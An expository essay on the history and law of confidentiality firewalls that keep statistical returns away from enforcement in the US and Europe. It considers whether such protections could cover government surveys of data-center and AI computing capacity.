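# Legal firewalls between statistical data and enforcement, and whether AI compute statistics could have one

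## Why statistical agencies promise not to help enforcement

A tax office or regulator collects information about individual taxpayers or firms so that it can act on what it learns. A statistical agency, such as the US Census Bureau, collects information to describe a whole population or industry, and it uses each firm's answers only to calculate totals and averages. US law keeps answers collected for statistics away from officials who might use them against whoever gave them. Such a rule is a firewall between statistics and enforcement. American officials created it first for factories and later for households, so the history of business data is a natural place to look for evidence on whether companies would trust a similar promise about the computing capacity of their data centers and AI systems.

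In the first decade of the twentieth century, American manufacturers sent the Census Bureau reports on their factories under a pledge of secrecy. The Census Bureau was part of the Department of Commerce and Labor, as was the Bureau of Corporations, which investigated big companies when trust-busting was one of President Theodore Roosevelt's main projects. Bureau of Corporations officials asked to read the manufacturers' reports. The department's secretary ordered the census director to open them, but the director refused because the manufacturers had answered under the pledge. The dispute went up to the cabinet. Anderson and Seltzer (2009), in *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, count it among many challenges, some of them successful, to statistical agencies' promises to firms.

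The terms for such a dispute now come from the U.S. Code (2022), the compilation of federal statutes. Each manufacturer was a respondent, which means any person or organization that an agency asks or requires to supply information, that supplies it, or that the information is about. The census statute has its own definition, in the U.S. Code's *13 USC 1*, which explicitly names corporations, companies and partnerships as well as individuals. A return is the completed form that a respondent sends in.

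An aggregate is a total or table that combines many respondents' answers, but combining answers does not always hide them. If a county has a single paper mill, the county's total for paper is that mill's output. If it has two, each mill can subtract its own figure to get the other's. The law therefore treats data as identifiable if someone could reasonably work out, directly or indirectly, which respondent they describe, even if no respondent is named. When a table prints row and column totals, blanking out only the sensitive figure does not protect it, because a reader can recover it by subtraction. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Confidentiality and Privacy* explains that at least four blanks are needed: the sensitive figure, a second in its row, a third in its column, and a fourth in the second's column and the third's row.

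A statistical purpose is describing, estimating or analyzing groups without identifying their members. The U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency*, in the official text of March 2026, defines a nonstatistical purpose as any other use of data in identifiable form. This includes administrative, regulatory, law-enforcement and adjudicatory uses, and anything else that affects the rights, privileges or benefits of a particular respondent. The restriction depends on how the data is used, not on which official uses it. An antitrust lawyer may decide to investigate the steel industry based on its published totals, but may not open an individual steelmaker's return.

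In *The (Real and Imagined) Bounds of Statistical Purpose*, Wood (2026) sorts current interpretations of "statistical purpose" into eight strands. The most contested is that a statistical purpose must do no harm. A table that identifies nobody can still help officials act against a whole group, but the US definition of a nonstatistical purpose doesn't cover that case because it concerns identifiable data and particular respondents.

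### The bargain

With this promise, a statistical agency gives up the power to hurt respondents, or to help anyone else do so, in the hope of getting better answers. It wants every respondent to answer promptly and truthfully, but a respondent may have good reasons to do neither. A firm that reports high output may fear that it will face a tax bill, a prosecution or a new regulation, or that a competitor will learn its costs. Anderson and Seltzer add that businesses wanted to keep their returns from congressional investigators and prying journalists.

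Congress gave this reasoning in the findings that introduce the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), one of the two main statutes now in force. It found that a confidentiality pledge assures the public that no agency will use the information against the people or organizations concerned, and that a decline in trust makes statistics less accurate and less complete. The U.S. Supreme Court gave a similar account of the census in *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), explaining that the assurances were meant to encourage public cooperation. Australian officials had reached the same view long before. In the 1890s, statisticians at the agency that preceded the Australian Bureau of Statistics were willing to destroy individual schedules to keep them confidential.

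Governments also compel firms to answer, but a fine is better at getting a form back than at getting accurate answers, because the agency often has no independent record against which to check a firm's figures. If the agency breaks its promise, one return may settle an investigator's case, but the statisticians' work becomes harder because they must go back next year to the same firm and to every other firm that has heard what happened.

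*Deciphering & Interpreting "For Statistical Purposes"* (Keller and Hawes, 2023) traces the current definitions of that phrase to "functional separation", the principle behind the bargain, which a federal privacy commission described in 1977. Census officials had by then been defending the practice for about seventy years.

### Firewall, secrecy and public-records exemption

"Confidential" can refer to several protections, and a return can have one without the others. Secrecy means that nobody publishes the return or gossips about it. A firewall means that no official uses it against the respondent. An exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that opens government records to the public, means that a journalist or competitor cannot obtain it by filing a request.

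A census office could keep the paper mill's return out of every newspaper and still give it to a tax inspector, which would be secrecy without a firewall. An exemption from public-records requests would not prevent this, because the inspector is not requesting the return as a member of the public. Congress has since tied the exemption to the firewall. Under the U.S. Code, answering a public-records request with statistical data collected under a pledge of confidentiality counts as a nonstatistical purpose.

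*The Missing History of the Disclosure of Individual Responses* (Anderson 2022) finds that for most of the country's history, census law and policy provided for the release of individual answers while banning publications that revealed anyone's identity. Anderson calls the two policies "seemingly contradictory". They are less contradictory if secrecy and the firewall are treated as separate protections, because officials had promised not to publish a person's answers but had promised much less about what the government itself might do with them.

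### From factories to households, 1880 to 1930

Census secrecy in the United States began with businesses. From 1790 to 1840, census takers posted the population returns in public places so that neighbors could correct them. Questions about business met more resistance. In 1820 the government asked manufacturers fourteen questions about capital, wages, machinery and products, and Secretary of State John Quincy Adams told the census takers that answers were voluntary. The results were so poor that Congress dropped manufacturing from the 1830 census. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Protections Evolve Continuously to Address Emerging Threats* (2020) attributes the poor results to fear of competitors. That is probably part of the reason, but Robert C. Davis, a sociologist who wrote a history of census confidentiality for a federal advisory committee, blames the failure of the first attempt to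 survey manufacturers, in 1810, on vague instructions and careless enumerators as well as on reluctant firms.

When the manufacturing questions returned in 1840, the government offered secrecy to people who were worried about enforcement. Officials told census takers to treat whatever they heard about people's business as "strictly confidential", and pointed out that the printed tables would contain no names. Several counties in Virginia, Georgia, Alabama and Louisiana still refused to answer the economic questions, and a leading southern journal, which Davis quotes, asked whether the inquiry was a precursor to direct taxes.

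In 1880 Congress gave census secrecy legal force. Enumerators swore not to disclose what they collected, and faced a fine of up to $500 for disclosing "statistics of property or business". But they also had to file a list with the county clerk of the names, ages, sex and color of everyone they had counted, so the law protected information about businesses more than information about people. That October a rumor spread that the Census Office was connected with the Bradstreet agency, which sold information about the standing of firms. Francis Amasa Walker, the superintendent of the census, called it a "ridiculous slander" and assured manufacturers that no commercial agency or person had seen, or would see, a single figure in their returns. His promise of secrecy addressed a fear of private snooping, not of government enforcement. Anderson and Seltzer point out that the federal government then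 regulated so little that its officials seldom had any use for a statistical return.

That changed within a generation. Congress gave the federal government power to investigate antitrust violations and regulate railroad rates, and set up permanent agencies to do so. It made the census office permanent in 1902, and a year later the office moved into the same department as the Bureau of Corporations. These changes led to the quarrel over the manufacturers' returns. The cabinet backed the census director against his own secretary, deciding that the government should not use the returns in that way. This account comes from the statistician Walter Willcox, who published his recollection in 1914 and acknowledged that his memory or his information might be wrong. If he was right, the decision went well beyond Walker's assurance about who outside the government might see a return, because it limited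 what the government itself could do with the returns it already held.

Because a cabinet decision does not bind anyone for long, census officials used the preparations for the 1910 census to get the rule into statute. Section 24 of the U.S. *1909 Census Act* required the officers of every factory, mine and quarry to answer the census, on pain of a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. In return, section 25 protected the firms' answers. The information "shall be used only for the statistical purposes for which it is supplied", the Census Office could publish nothing that identified an establishment, and only its sworn employees could examine the individual reports.

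In 1910, households did not have the legal firewall that firms had. Section 25 applied only to what firms supplied under section 24, and section 32 let the director send certified copies of population and farm returns to any governor or court of record that asked. Employees who leaked either kind of return risked a fine of up to $1,000 and two years in prison, but only if they acted without the director's authority.

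In a proclamation of 15 March 1910, President William Howard Taft declared that the census had nothing to do with taxation, army or jury service, school attendance, immigration or the enforcement of any law, and that nobody could be harmed by answering. He was promising everyone, including families, a firewall between the census and enforcement. But it was only a proclamation, and during the First World War officials in the Wilson administration argued that it lacked the force of law. They used individual answers from the 1910 census against men who had not registered for the draft.

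Through the 1920s, the law still protected firms' census answers more than those of individuals. In 1920 the Justice Department asked census officials in Toledo, Ohio, for information on individuals' citizenship to use in deportation cases. The legal opinion that followed, as summarized by the U.S. Census Bureau, kept the distinction Congress had made. The director could not disclose what private businesses had reported, but had discretion over the answers of individuals. Two years later the census director, William Mott Steuart, admitted to Willcox that his bureau was regularly giving the Internal Revenue Bureau the ages of children so that it could enforce a tax on establishments that employed child labor. He was unhappy about it. The lack of protection for households had weakened the protection for firms, since tax collectors did not need an employer's own return if they could learn its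 workers' ages from the population census.

Outside the Census Bureau, officials sometimes could do little to protect their data except refuse to hand it over. In the 1920s, a congressional committee wanted figures on individual automobile manufacturers from Ethelbert Stewart, the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, and its chairman threatened him with a subpoena. "You do, and I'll burn them first," Stewart is supposed to have replied. The story reached print decades later, secondhand through a colleague, so the quote may have been embellished.

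Congress closed most of the gap in June 1929, with the support of census officials. Section 11 of the U.S. Congress's *An Act To provide for the fifteenth and subsequent decennial censuses* (1929) repeats the old section 25 almost word for word, with two changes. It extends the restriction to statistical purposes from the returns of productive establishments to all information furnished under the Act, and it words the ban on identifying publications to cover any "establishment or individual". Section 18 still allowed the director to give governors and courts copies of population and farm returns, a permission that lasted until 1976, but an attached proviso barred anyone from using information furnished under the Act to the detriment of the persons to whom it related.

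The next year, the Women's Bureau of the Department of Labor asked the Census Bureau for a list of women living in Rochester, New York, with their names, addresses, occupations and employment status. The Census Bureau referred the request to Attorney General William D. Mitchell, who concluded on 29 September 1930 that the new statute did not permit the release. The ruling is more telling than a refusal to the police would have been, because the Women's Bureau was not a tax or police agency and had no evident wish to punish anyone on the list. The Census Bureau says it afterwards routinely refused similar requests from law-enforcement and security agencies, including requests to check the addresses that suspects in drug and immigration cases had given as alibis.

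## Functional separation between statistics and administration

Mitchell's ruling covered only the census. Other federal agencies ran surveys under different laws, and even in the 1970s no general statute protected research data. The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), a report to President Jimmy Carter, set out one principle for all of them, functional separation. Under this principle, the government may not use information it collected about a person for research or statistics to make any "administrative or other decision" about that person.

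The commission wanted to protect people who answer a survey from official action they could not have foreseen, and to preserve the public trust on which surveys depend. It admitted that the separation "cannot be absolute in practice" and proposed some exceptions. Researchers could disclose an identifiable record to prevent an imminent injury, to satisfy an audit that Congress had authorized, or to deposit it in the National Archives. A court could order disclosure to investigate the researchers themselves, but nobody could then use the record as evidence against anyone else. A person whose record was disclosed in any other way could sue both the agency that released it and the agency that requested it.

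The commission's recommendations covered only individuals, defined as citizens or permanent residents of the United States. They did not cover companies' returns. Companies got general protection only in 2002, when Congress passed CIPSEA, which covered organizations as well as individuals.

### The one-way flow

Administrators may give statisticians identifiable records, but statisticians may give back only aggregates or anonymous data. Suppose a paper mill reports 40 employees to the tax office and 60 to a statistical survey. A statistician with lawful access to the tax file who notices the discrepancy may phone the mill and correct the survey figure. If the mill had not answered the survey, she could have used the tax figure instead. But she may not correct the tax file or tell the tax office that the mill may owe it money. Tax officials see only the survey's published tables, which may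 prompt them to audit the industry but won't show which mills to suspect.

The commission allowed records to pass to statisticians only where the statisticians could show a need for them and protect them strictly. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Memorandum Recommendation No.R (97) 18* (1997), a commentary on data-protection rules for statistics, points out that reusing records spares respondents from answering the same question twice, saves statisticians money, and lets them benefit from checks that the first collector has already made.

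The firewall protects the data a statistical agency holds, but it doesn't stop enforcement agencies from getting the same information separately. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2017) describes a system in which American exporters file information about their shipments electronically. The Census Bureau uses the filings for trade statistics and keeps its data confidential. Export-enforcement agencies get their own data from the same system and use it to administer the export laws. The Bureau's confidentiality therefore gives exporters little protection, because the enforcement agencies don't need its data.

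### Law, organization and technology

A government can separate statistical and administrative uses of data by law, by organization and by technology. A law can do this by limiting how the data may be used. Such a limit proved valuable in the 1970s, when the National Center for Health Statistics cited its statute in refusing to give identifiable data on family planning procedures to another part of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. That office wanted to check whether the consent procedures for sterilization were adequate. The department's secretary could have overruled the center but didn't. The Privacy Protection Study Commission thought he might well have done so if the statute's legislative history had been less clear.

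The request is uncomfortable because officials made it to protect patients, yet a firewall with an exception for every good cause would protect very little. The commission concluded that an official responsible for both research and administration is badly placed to judge such a request, and that Congress should therefore set the criteria by statute.

Organizational separation puts statisticians in their own unit, apart from the staff who make policy or enforce rules. The National Academies consider this necessary for a statistical agency's credibility. It also means that when an investigator requests data, the person who receives the request is not trying to win an enforcement case.

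Technical separation includes separate computer systems, restricted access and code numbers in place of names. It matters most where statisticians work mainly from administrative files. In the Nordic countries, they link those files through personal identification numbers, which the Council of Europe says only very few, closely monitored staff can access. These safeguards can stop an official from looking at files without permission, or record what he did, but they can do little if a legislature changes the law and orders the statisticians to open the files.

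### The Trust Regulation

In October 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that coordinates federal statistics, published the most detailed American rules on organizational separation, known as the Trust Regulation. The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) counts 16 federal statistical agencies and units, including the Census Bureau and the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency inside the Department of Energy.

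The regulation gives the commission's phrase "functional separation" a more concrete meaning. Each statistical unit must stay separate from administrative, regulatory, law-enforcement and policymaking work by keeping exclusive authority over who may access its confidential data and the systems that hold it. The parent department must ensure the unit has this authority. If another rule gives control to a different official, that official must delegate it to the unit's head unless a statute forbids it. Department staff, including the department's head, may not look at confidential data unless the unit's head has designated them as agents. Under these rules, the secretary who ordered the census director to open the manufacturers' reports in the 1900s would have had no power to give that order.

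Other provisions are meant to expose breaches and limit pressure from the department. The unit must log who opened its confidential data and when. If an unauthorized person gains access to the data, the unit must tell the department's head and the chief statistician, the OMB official who oversees the statistical system. The unit and the department then have 30 days to report how they fixed the problem. Departments must also let their statisticians choose their own methods, manage their own staff and publish results without clearance from outside the unit.

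The Trust Regulation took effect on 10 December 2024, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described it as current policy in January 2026. The Office of Management and Budget's *2026 Agenda of Federal Regulations* (2026), published in August, lists only one planned rule, on federal grants and other assistance. This is weak evidence that the Trust Regulation is safe from change, because the agenda leaves out directives on agencies' internal management.

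It is harder to tell whether departments are obeying the rule. Each department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, must review compliance at least every three years, but the first regular review may not take place before 10 December 2026. The reviewers will have fewer staff than OMB could have expected when it wrote the rule. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, reports that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024. Wogan (2025), in *The Public Trust Rule Turns One*, describes an event at which Nancy Potok, a former chief statistician, asked what happens if a department doesn't comply. The regulation provides for remedial action against a statistical unit that persistently fails to comply, but its section on compliance names no penalty for the parent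 department.

The rules also assume that the head of the statistical unit is not part of the department's leadership. *Oversight Issues Observed During the 2026 Census Test*, a September 2026 alert from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, identified George Cook as the person performing the functions of the Census Bureau's director. Cook was also chief of staff to the department's under secretary for economic affairs. Nothing in the alert suggests that he misused census data. But the regulation reserves the decision about access for the director so that the department can't make it, and Cook was performing the director's functions while working for the department's leadership.

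### Germany, Europe and the United Nations

In Germany the separation has constitutional force. The 1983 census law let local authorities compare census answers with their population registers and correct the registers, but barred them from using what they learned against the person who had answered. On 15 December 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provision despite this safeguard, but let most of the census stand. The court accepted that a state can't name in advance every use it will make of its statistics. It reasoned that the state must therefore keep individual answers separate from administration, and that a law combining statistical and administrative uses left people unable to tell what their answers would be used for. Germany held the census in 1987 under a new law.

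The judgment sets a strict standard, because correcting an address in a register is about as mild as an administrative use can be. A promise not to harm respondents did not make up for letting administrators see their answers. But companies should be careful about relying on the judgment, because the court based its decision on a right to informational self-determination, derived from human dignity and the free development of personality.

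The Council of Europe's 1997 recommendation, which isn't legally binding, also concentrates on people. Its memorandum distinguishes individual use of personal data from collective use. Officials may use statistical data for general decisions, such as a law or a scale of tax rates, but not to decide what a particular person owes. The memorandum accepts that a general decision will leave some people worse off, but it rules out any connection between having supplied information and becoming the subject of an individual decision.

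Firms are better protected under the United Nations' *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, which its Statistical Commission adopted in 1994. Under these principles, individual data are to be confidential and used only for statistics "whether they refer to natural or legal persons" (quoted in Sivinski 2023, *Statistical Purposes*), and a company is a legal person. The European Union's basic law on official statistics, Regulation 223/2009, defines use for statistical purposes as "exclusive use for the development and production of statistical results and analyses" (quoted in Keller and Hawes).

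EU privacy law goes further than the American definition in one respect. Wood cites a recital, or explanatory passage, in the General Data Protection Regulation under which neither the personal data nor the statistical results may be used to support a decision about a particular person. An American tax inspector may use the published average wage in paper mills to question one owner's tax return. The recital seems to rule this out in the EU, but it protects only individuals, so it would not apply if the mill were a company.

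### Hard cases

Statistical agencies need a list of businesses to decide whom to survey, and it contains little more than names, addresses and industries. Under the Council of Europe's approach, one statistical office may pass the list to another because both will use it for statistics. A regulator may not have it to find unlicensed firms, because that would be using identifiable data to act against particular firms. For data centers, the list could be the statisticians' most useful data for a regulator, since inspectors can't visit sites they don't know about. The regulator may compile its own list from permits and give the statisticians a copy, but it can't ask for their improved version in return.

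The US Supreme Court rejected a similar request in *Baldrige v. Shapiro*. Officials in Denver wanted information about vacant homes from the Census Bureau's address list to challenge the city's 1980 population count. Wood recounts that they argued an accurate count was exactly the statistical purpose for which the bureau had gathered the information. The court replied that Congress had not meant local governments to be the bureau's "monitors", so having a statistical purpose did not entitle outsiders to the data.

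Program evaluation is harder to classify as statistical or administrative. Suppose a government subsidizes efficient cooling equipment and links the list of recipients to their answers in an energy survey. It could use the same linked file to estimate the average saving, which is statistics, and to find out which recipients never installed the equipment, which is enforcement. Under a test proposed by the Privacy Protection Study Commission, work counts as research if it gains nothing from identifying particular individuals. If it does gain something, officials can't promise confidentiality. The test is good, but officials have to apply it before anyone collects the data, because the temptation to identify individuals comes afterward.

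By 1977, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, was already arguing that it might need to question past participants in experimental programs. The commission was somewhat sympathetic, since a person who receives benefits from a pilot program has arguably accepted obligations in return. A firm that takes a subsidy is in much the same position. More recent advocates of linking data have also asked for stronger firewalls. Sivinski quotes OMB's account of a federal commission on evidence-based policymaking, which called for "strict structural and institutional separation" because wider access for statistical work could put data at greater risk of being used for other purposes.

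American statisticians disagree most about tables made to order for an enforcement agency, because the US definition allows such tables as long as they identify nobody. Keller and Hawes class several tabulations of ethnic groups that the Census Bureau produced in wartime and after 2001 as "grey areas".

Wood contrasts two views. Raymond Okamura, writing about the wartime tables on Japanese Americans, argued that the Census Bureau had used people's answers for a purpose other than the one they gave them for, and had clearly harmed them by doing so. Hermann Habermann, a former chief statistician, held that the confidentiality provisions of Title 13, the census law, don't prohibit the use of aggregates, even when it may harm particular groups.

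Habermann's reading better fits the original idea of functional separation. A table about a neighborhood exposes everyone who lives there, including those who refused to answer, so no individual suffers for having cooperated. But this defense is much weaker for an industry with a few large companies. If one company accounts for most of a total, its answer largely determines what the regulator sees, so harm to the group is nearly the same as harm to the respondent.

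Some definitions take harm into account. New Zealand's rules, as Keller and Hawes summarize them, require the government's statistician to consider any risk of harm before approving research. Wood proposes a new definition that would require safeguards to ensure that nobody faces more than a minimal risk of harm from the use of their information. This test, if read broadly, would cause problems for business statistics, because accurate figures on pollution or energy use often lead to rules that cost firms money. Wood's wording refers to individuals and leaves open whether companies would count.

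The American Statistical Association is the main US professional body for statisticians. Its report *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) recommends ensuring that data collected for statistical purposes "cannot be used for enforcement and regulation". This wording is probably broader than the association intended. Taken literally, it would stop a regulator from relying on a published industry total, which is one of the uses official statistics are meant for.

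## What Title 13 and CIPSEA forbid

Title 13 automatically protects a company's return when the Census Bureau collects it under the census law. CIPSEA protects a return only if the agency that collected it promised to use it solely for statistics. Officials at other agencies can therefore leave a return without CIPSEA protection, either by forgetting to make that promise or by deciding not to.

### Which data each statute covers

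Section 9 of Title 13 of the U.S. Code protects all information that respondents furnish under the census law, whether they are households or steel companies and whether their answers are compulsory or voluntary. The protection of voluntary answers became doubtful after Congress rewrote the census statutes in 1954 and left out an express reference to voluntary surveys. In 1962 the acting attorney general concluded that voluntary answers were still protected, because Congress would have explained so large a change if it had intended one. *Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, relies on that conclusion. As an exception, Section 9 does not protect information taken from public records for the census of governments.

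CIPSEA covers information only if an agency acquires it under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 44*. A statistical survey without a pledge isn't covered, and neither are license applications that an office promises to keep secret but uses to decide who gets a license. The CIO Council's *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (2002)*, a summary from a federal body of technology chiefs, says that any federal agency can collect data on these terms. But only a recognized statistical agency or unit may bring in outsiders to work on the data.

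The same agency can hold protected and unprotected data. CIPSEA requires a statistical agency to clearly distinguish any data it collects for nonstatistical purposes and to tell the public about that use before collecting them. Congress added a clause that bars the EIA from releasing identifiable data for nonstatistical purposes under six named provisions of energy law, but only if the EIA acquired the data under a pledge of confidentiality and designated them for exclusively statistical use. The EIA's other data remain under the energy laws that governed all of its data before 2002.

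An agency planning a survey of data centers would thus have to decide, before it sent out any forms, whether anyone in government would need the individual answers. CIPSEA protects information that an agency acquired under a pledge, so a later pledge wouldn't cover answers the agency had already collected. The agency also couldn't take back a pledge it had already given, although nothing in CIPSEA would stop it from dropping the pledge from the following year's form.

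### Who may see a return, and for what purpose

Section 9(a) of Title 13 binds the Secretary of Commerce, every other officer and employee of the Commerce Department, and local officials who serve as census liaisons. Paragraph (1), the firewall, forbids them to use information furnished under the title for anything except "the statistical purposes for which it is supplied". Paragraph (2) forbids any publication that would let a reader identify the data of a particular establishment or individual. Paragraph (3) forbids them to let anyone except sworn officers and employees of "the Department or bureau or agency thereof" examine individual reports.

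Those last words cover the whole Commerce Department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced AI chips. Read alone, paragraph (3) would let a sworn official of that bureau examine a data center's return. Paragraph (1) would still forbid him to use it in an export case, and the Trust Regulation now bars him from examining it unless the census director designates him as an agent. But a later administration could rewrite that regulation. The statute itself protects a firm from other parts of the Commerce Department mainly by limiting how they may use its return, and it is hard to prove that an official who has read a return made no use of it.

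Outsiders can get access under Title 13 as temporary staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025), the Secretary may take on such staff from other federal agencies, state and local governments and private organizations, provided they swear a lifelong oath to observe section 9. Academic researchers go through a background investigation and fingerprinting, and should expect to wait 12 to 24 weeks for approval. A regulator's employee could in principle join the temporary staff, but only to do work that Title 13 authorizes.

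CIPSEA similarly binds outsiders who handle protected data, whom it calls agents. An agent may be a contractor, including one who maintains the database, a university researcher or someone working for another government body. Agents must agree in writing to obey the laws that protect the data, and they work under the control of the agency's staff. Like the agency's officers and employees, they must use the data exclusively for statistical purposes and protect them as the agency pledged.

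Title 13 limits the use of information to the purposes "for which it is supplied". This could mean that each answer may be used only for the survey that collected it, which would be narrower than CIPSEA's "exclusively statistical purposes", but the difference is probably small in practice. The Congressional Research Service explains section 9 of Title 13 by quoting CIPSEA's broad definition, which covers any description or analysis of groups.

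CIPSEA allows an agency to disclose identifiable data for a nonstatistical purpose if the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves, and no other law forbids it. The head of the agency can therefore refuse even when the company consents. This is a useful safeguard because a regulator might ask the company to agree to the release, and a company waiting for a permit may not feel free to refuse. Section 9 of Title 13 has no general consent clause, but a respondent who wants the government to see its census answers can ask the Census Bureau for a copy and hand it over.

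### Section 8 and harm to respondents

The right to that copy comes from section 8(a) of Title 13, which allows the Secretary to give respondents transcripts of their own reports if they ask in writing and pay for the search. Heirs, successors and authorized agents may also ask, so a firm that took over a rival could request the rival's old returns.

Section 8(b) lets the Secretary sell statistical tables, including ones made to order, to other federal agencies, states, localities and private buyers, provided the tables don't disclose what any particular respondent reported. Section 8(c) bars anyone from using "information furnished under this section" to the detriment of a respondent or of another person to whom it relates, except to prosecute violations of Title 13. It derives from the proviso that Congress attached to the 1929 census act.

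Section 8(c) forbids using the copies and tables that the Secretary gives out under section 8 to harm the people they describe. The Office of Legal Counsel described the ban's scope that way in 2010, though loose quotations can make it seem to cover every census answer. Section 9 protects the returns in the Census Bureau's own files.

It is less clear whether section 8(c) stops a regulator from ordering a table and using it against an industry. The table is information furnished under section 8, and the regulator's action may be to the detriment of firms that responded. But a proper table discloses no firm's answers, so perhaps it doesn't "relate" to any of those firms. Habermann's view that Title 13 allows harmful uses of aggregates fits that reading. In an industry with five large companies, it is at least arguable that the table does relate to them and that section 8(c) forbids the use.

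In January 2026 the Census Bureau deleted 15 CFR 80.5, a regulation titled "Detrimental use of information" that repeated section 8(c). The Bureau explained in the Federal Register (2026) that the regulation was redundant because the statute is "self-executing", meaning that it takes effect without any regulation, and that restating a statute risks misinterpretation. At the same time it removed a warning about false statements on applications for census records. It made both changes without inviting public comment because it considered them uncontroversial.

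The Bureau was right about the law, because a regulation that only quotes a statute gives respondents no extra protection. Companies had particularly little to lose, since this regulation was part of the rules for people seeking personal information from old population records. The Bureau's other argument, that the two deleted sections merely drew attention to laws of which the public "is already presumed to be aware", was weaker. That legal presumption is a poor guide to what people filling in forms actually know, and a promise can encourage honest answers only from people who have heard of it.

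### What a court can compel

*Baldrige v. Shapiro*, the leading case on Title 13, combined Denver's request for the Census Bureau's address list with a similar one from Essex County, New Jersey. Officials in both places believed the Bureau had recorded occupied homes as vacant. Essex County made its request under the Freedom of Information Act, while Denver used discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other.

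Essex County and Denver both won at trial, and the judges tried to protect confidentiality while opening the lists. Everyone who used the county's list would have had to swear secrecy. In Denver's case, the judge ordered names removed, limited the list's use to correcting the census, and allowed Bureau officials to accompany the city's checkers. One appeals court upheld the order for Essex County and another overturned the order for Denver. In February 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the Census Bureau in both cases.

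On the public-records question, the Court applied an exemption for information that another statute specifically protects. One way a statute can qualify is by leaving the agency no discretion over disclosure, and the Court found that sections 8(b) and 9(a) leave the Census Bureau none. Essex County argued that Congress meant to protect only the identity of respondents. The Court answered that both sections refer to "information" and "data", so they protect the raw answers even if nobody can tell who gave them. That protection covered a list of vacant homes, although the Bureau had compiled its first version partly from commercial mailing lists. By the same reasoning, the Bureau could refuse to release a factory's figures even with the factory's name removed.

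Discovery was a harder question because it depends on what a litigant needs, and Denver needed the list badly. Most lower courts had held that an exemption from public-records requests doesn't automatically keep a document out of a lawsuit. The Court nevertheless held that Congress had created a privilege, which shields the data however important they are to the case. It reasoned that the public would not care why a judge had ordered disclosure. It also noted that Denver's checkers would probably speak to people who had answered the census, which would look like a breach even if the checkers had never seen a name.

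The protection probably covers companies as well as individuals, although Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion refers repeatedly to data reported by "individuals". Section 9(a) mentions establishments alongside individuals, section 8(b) protects "any particular respondent", and a federal trial court had refused in 1958 to give the Justice Department companies' census reports. A more important limit is that Congress can authorize disclosure, as the Court acknowledged.

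*Baldrige* interpreted only Title 13. CIPSEA's definition of a nonstatistical purpose already rules out disclosure under public-records law, but its protection against discovery in litigation is less certain. CIPSEA lists adjudication as a nonstatistical purpose and forbids disclosing identifiable data for any such purpose without consent, which gives a judge good grounds for finding a privilege. But its confidentiality provisions never use the word "privilege," and the Court noted in *Baldrige* that judges should read privileges narrowly.

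### The company's own copy

Section 9 of Title 13 protects the copies companies keep of their census reports. Congress added this protection in October 1962, after the Supreme Court had allowed antitrust investigators who couldn't get the originals to seek the copies instead. No part of the federal government may now require a respondent to produce its file copy, except the Secretary of Commerce in carrying out the census law. The copy is "immune from legal process", and nobody may use it as evidence in a judicial or administrative proceeding without the respondent's consent.

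The immunity covers copies of the report but not the facts in it. An investigator can still demand a paper mill's electricity bills and add them up, but can't demand a copy of the report in which the mill has totaled them, sorted them into the government's categories and vouched for the result.

Unlike section 9 of Title 13, CIPSEA's confidentiality provisions don't protect the copies of returns that respondents keep. Of the differences between the two statutes, this one should trouble a data center operator most. CIPSEA restricts the agency that acquired the information, along with its officers, employees and agents, but its confidentiality provisions don't mention respondents' copies. An EIA employee who gave an investigator a return collected under a pledge of confidentiality could therefore go to prison, but the investigator could subpoena the same document from the company that filed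 it. The company might object that the subpoena was irrelevant or too broad, but it couldn't cite a guarantee like section 9's.

### The Patriot Act opinion

On 4 January 2010, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Patriot Act of 2001 could not force the Secretary of Commerce to disclose census returns protected by Title 13. The Commerce Department's general counsel had asked because section 215 of the act let the FBI seek a court order for "any tangible things" for certain terrorism and intelligence investigations, and census returns are tangible things.

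Its argument started from the presumption that general laws about information do not override census confidentiality unless Congress has been very clear. Government lawyers had held this view for more than sixty years. In 1944 they applied it to a law that put federal records under the control of the National Archives and repealed all inconsistent laws. They concluded that census records could move to the Archives but that the Archivist could not open them.

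The Office of Legal Counsel had followed the same rule in *Relationship Between Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act of 1996* (1999). That opinion concerned a law that forbade any government "entity or official" to restrict the exchange of information about immigration status with the immigration service, "notwithstanding" any other law. The office reasoned that Congress had meant to restrain officials and local governments, not Congress itself, so a ban that Congress had written into the census statute still applied.

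The office also noted in 2010 that section 215 doesn't mention the census. Elsewhere in the Patriot Act, Congress had expressly overridden the confidentiality of certain federal education records, using the word "notwithstanding" and naming the protections, so it evidently knew how to do this when it wanted to. Senators who debated section 215 had raised concerns about medical, library and school records, but not about the census.

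The Justice Department was divided. Its National Security Division thought section 215 might well allow a court to order disclosure, and argued that a clause in the act called for reading its provisions as broadly as possible. The office replied that the clause applied only to provisions already held invalid. The FBI, which would have used the power, agreed with the Commerce Department.

The dissenting division had a reasonable case on the text alone, and the office conceded that "any tangible things" could be read to include census records, but it decided the matter on the basis of the presumption. The decision is less reassuring for companies that report to the EIA than for census respondents, because the office confined its analysis to census information in the Commerce Department's possession. Those companies could cite a 1980 opinion on which the office also relied. That opinion concluded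 that a general information-sharing statute did not allow safety reports collected under the motor-vehicle law to be passed to other agencies, partly because firms would report less fully if they expected regulators to read the results. CIPSEA's wording supports the same argument, but the companies would not have sixty years of precedent specific to their data.

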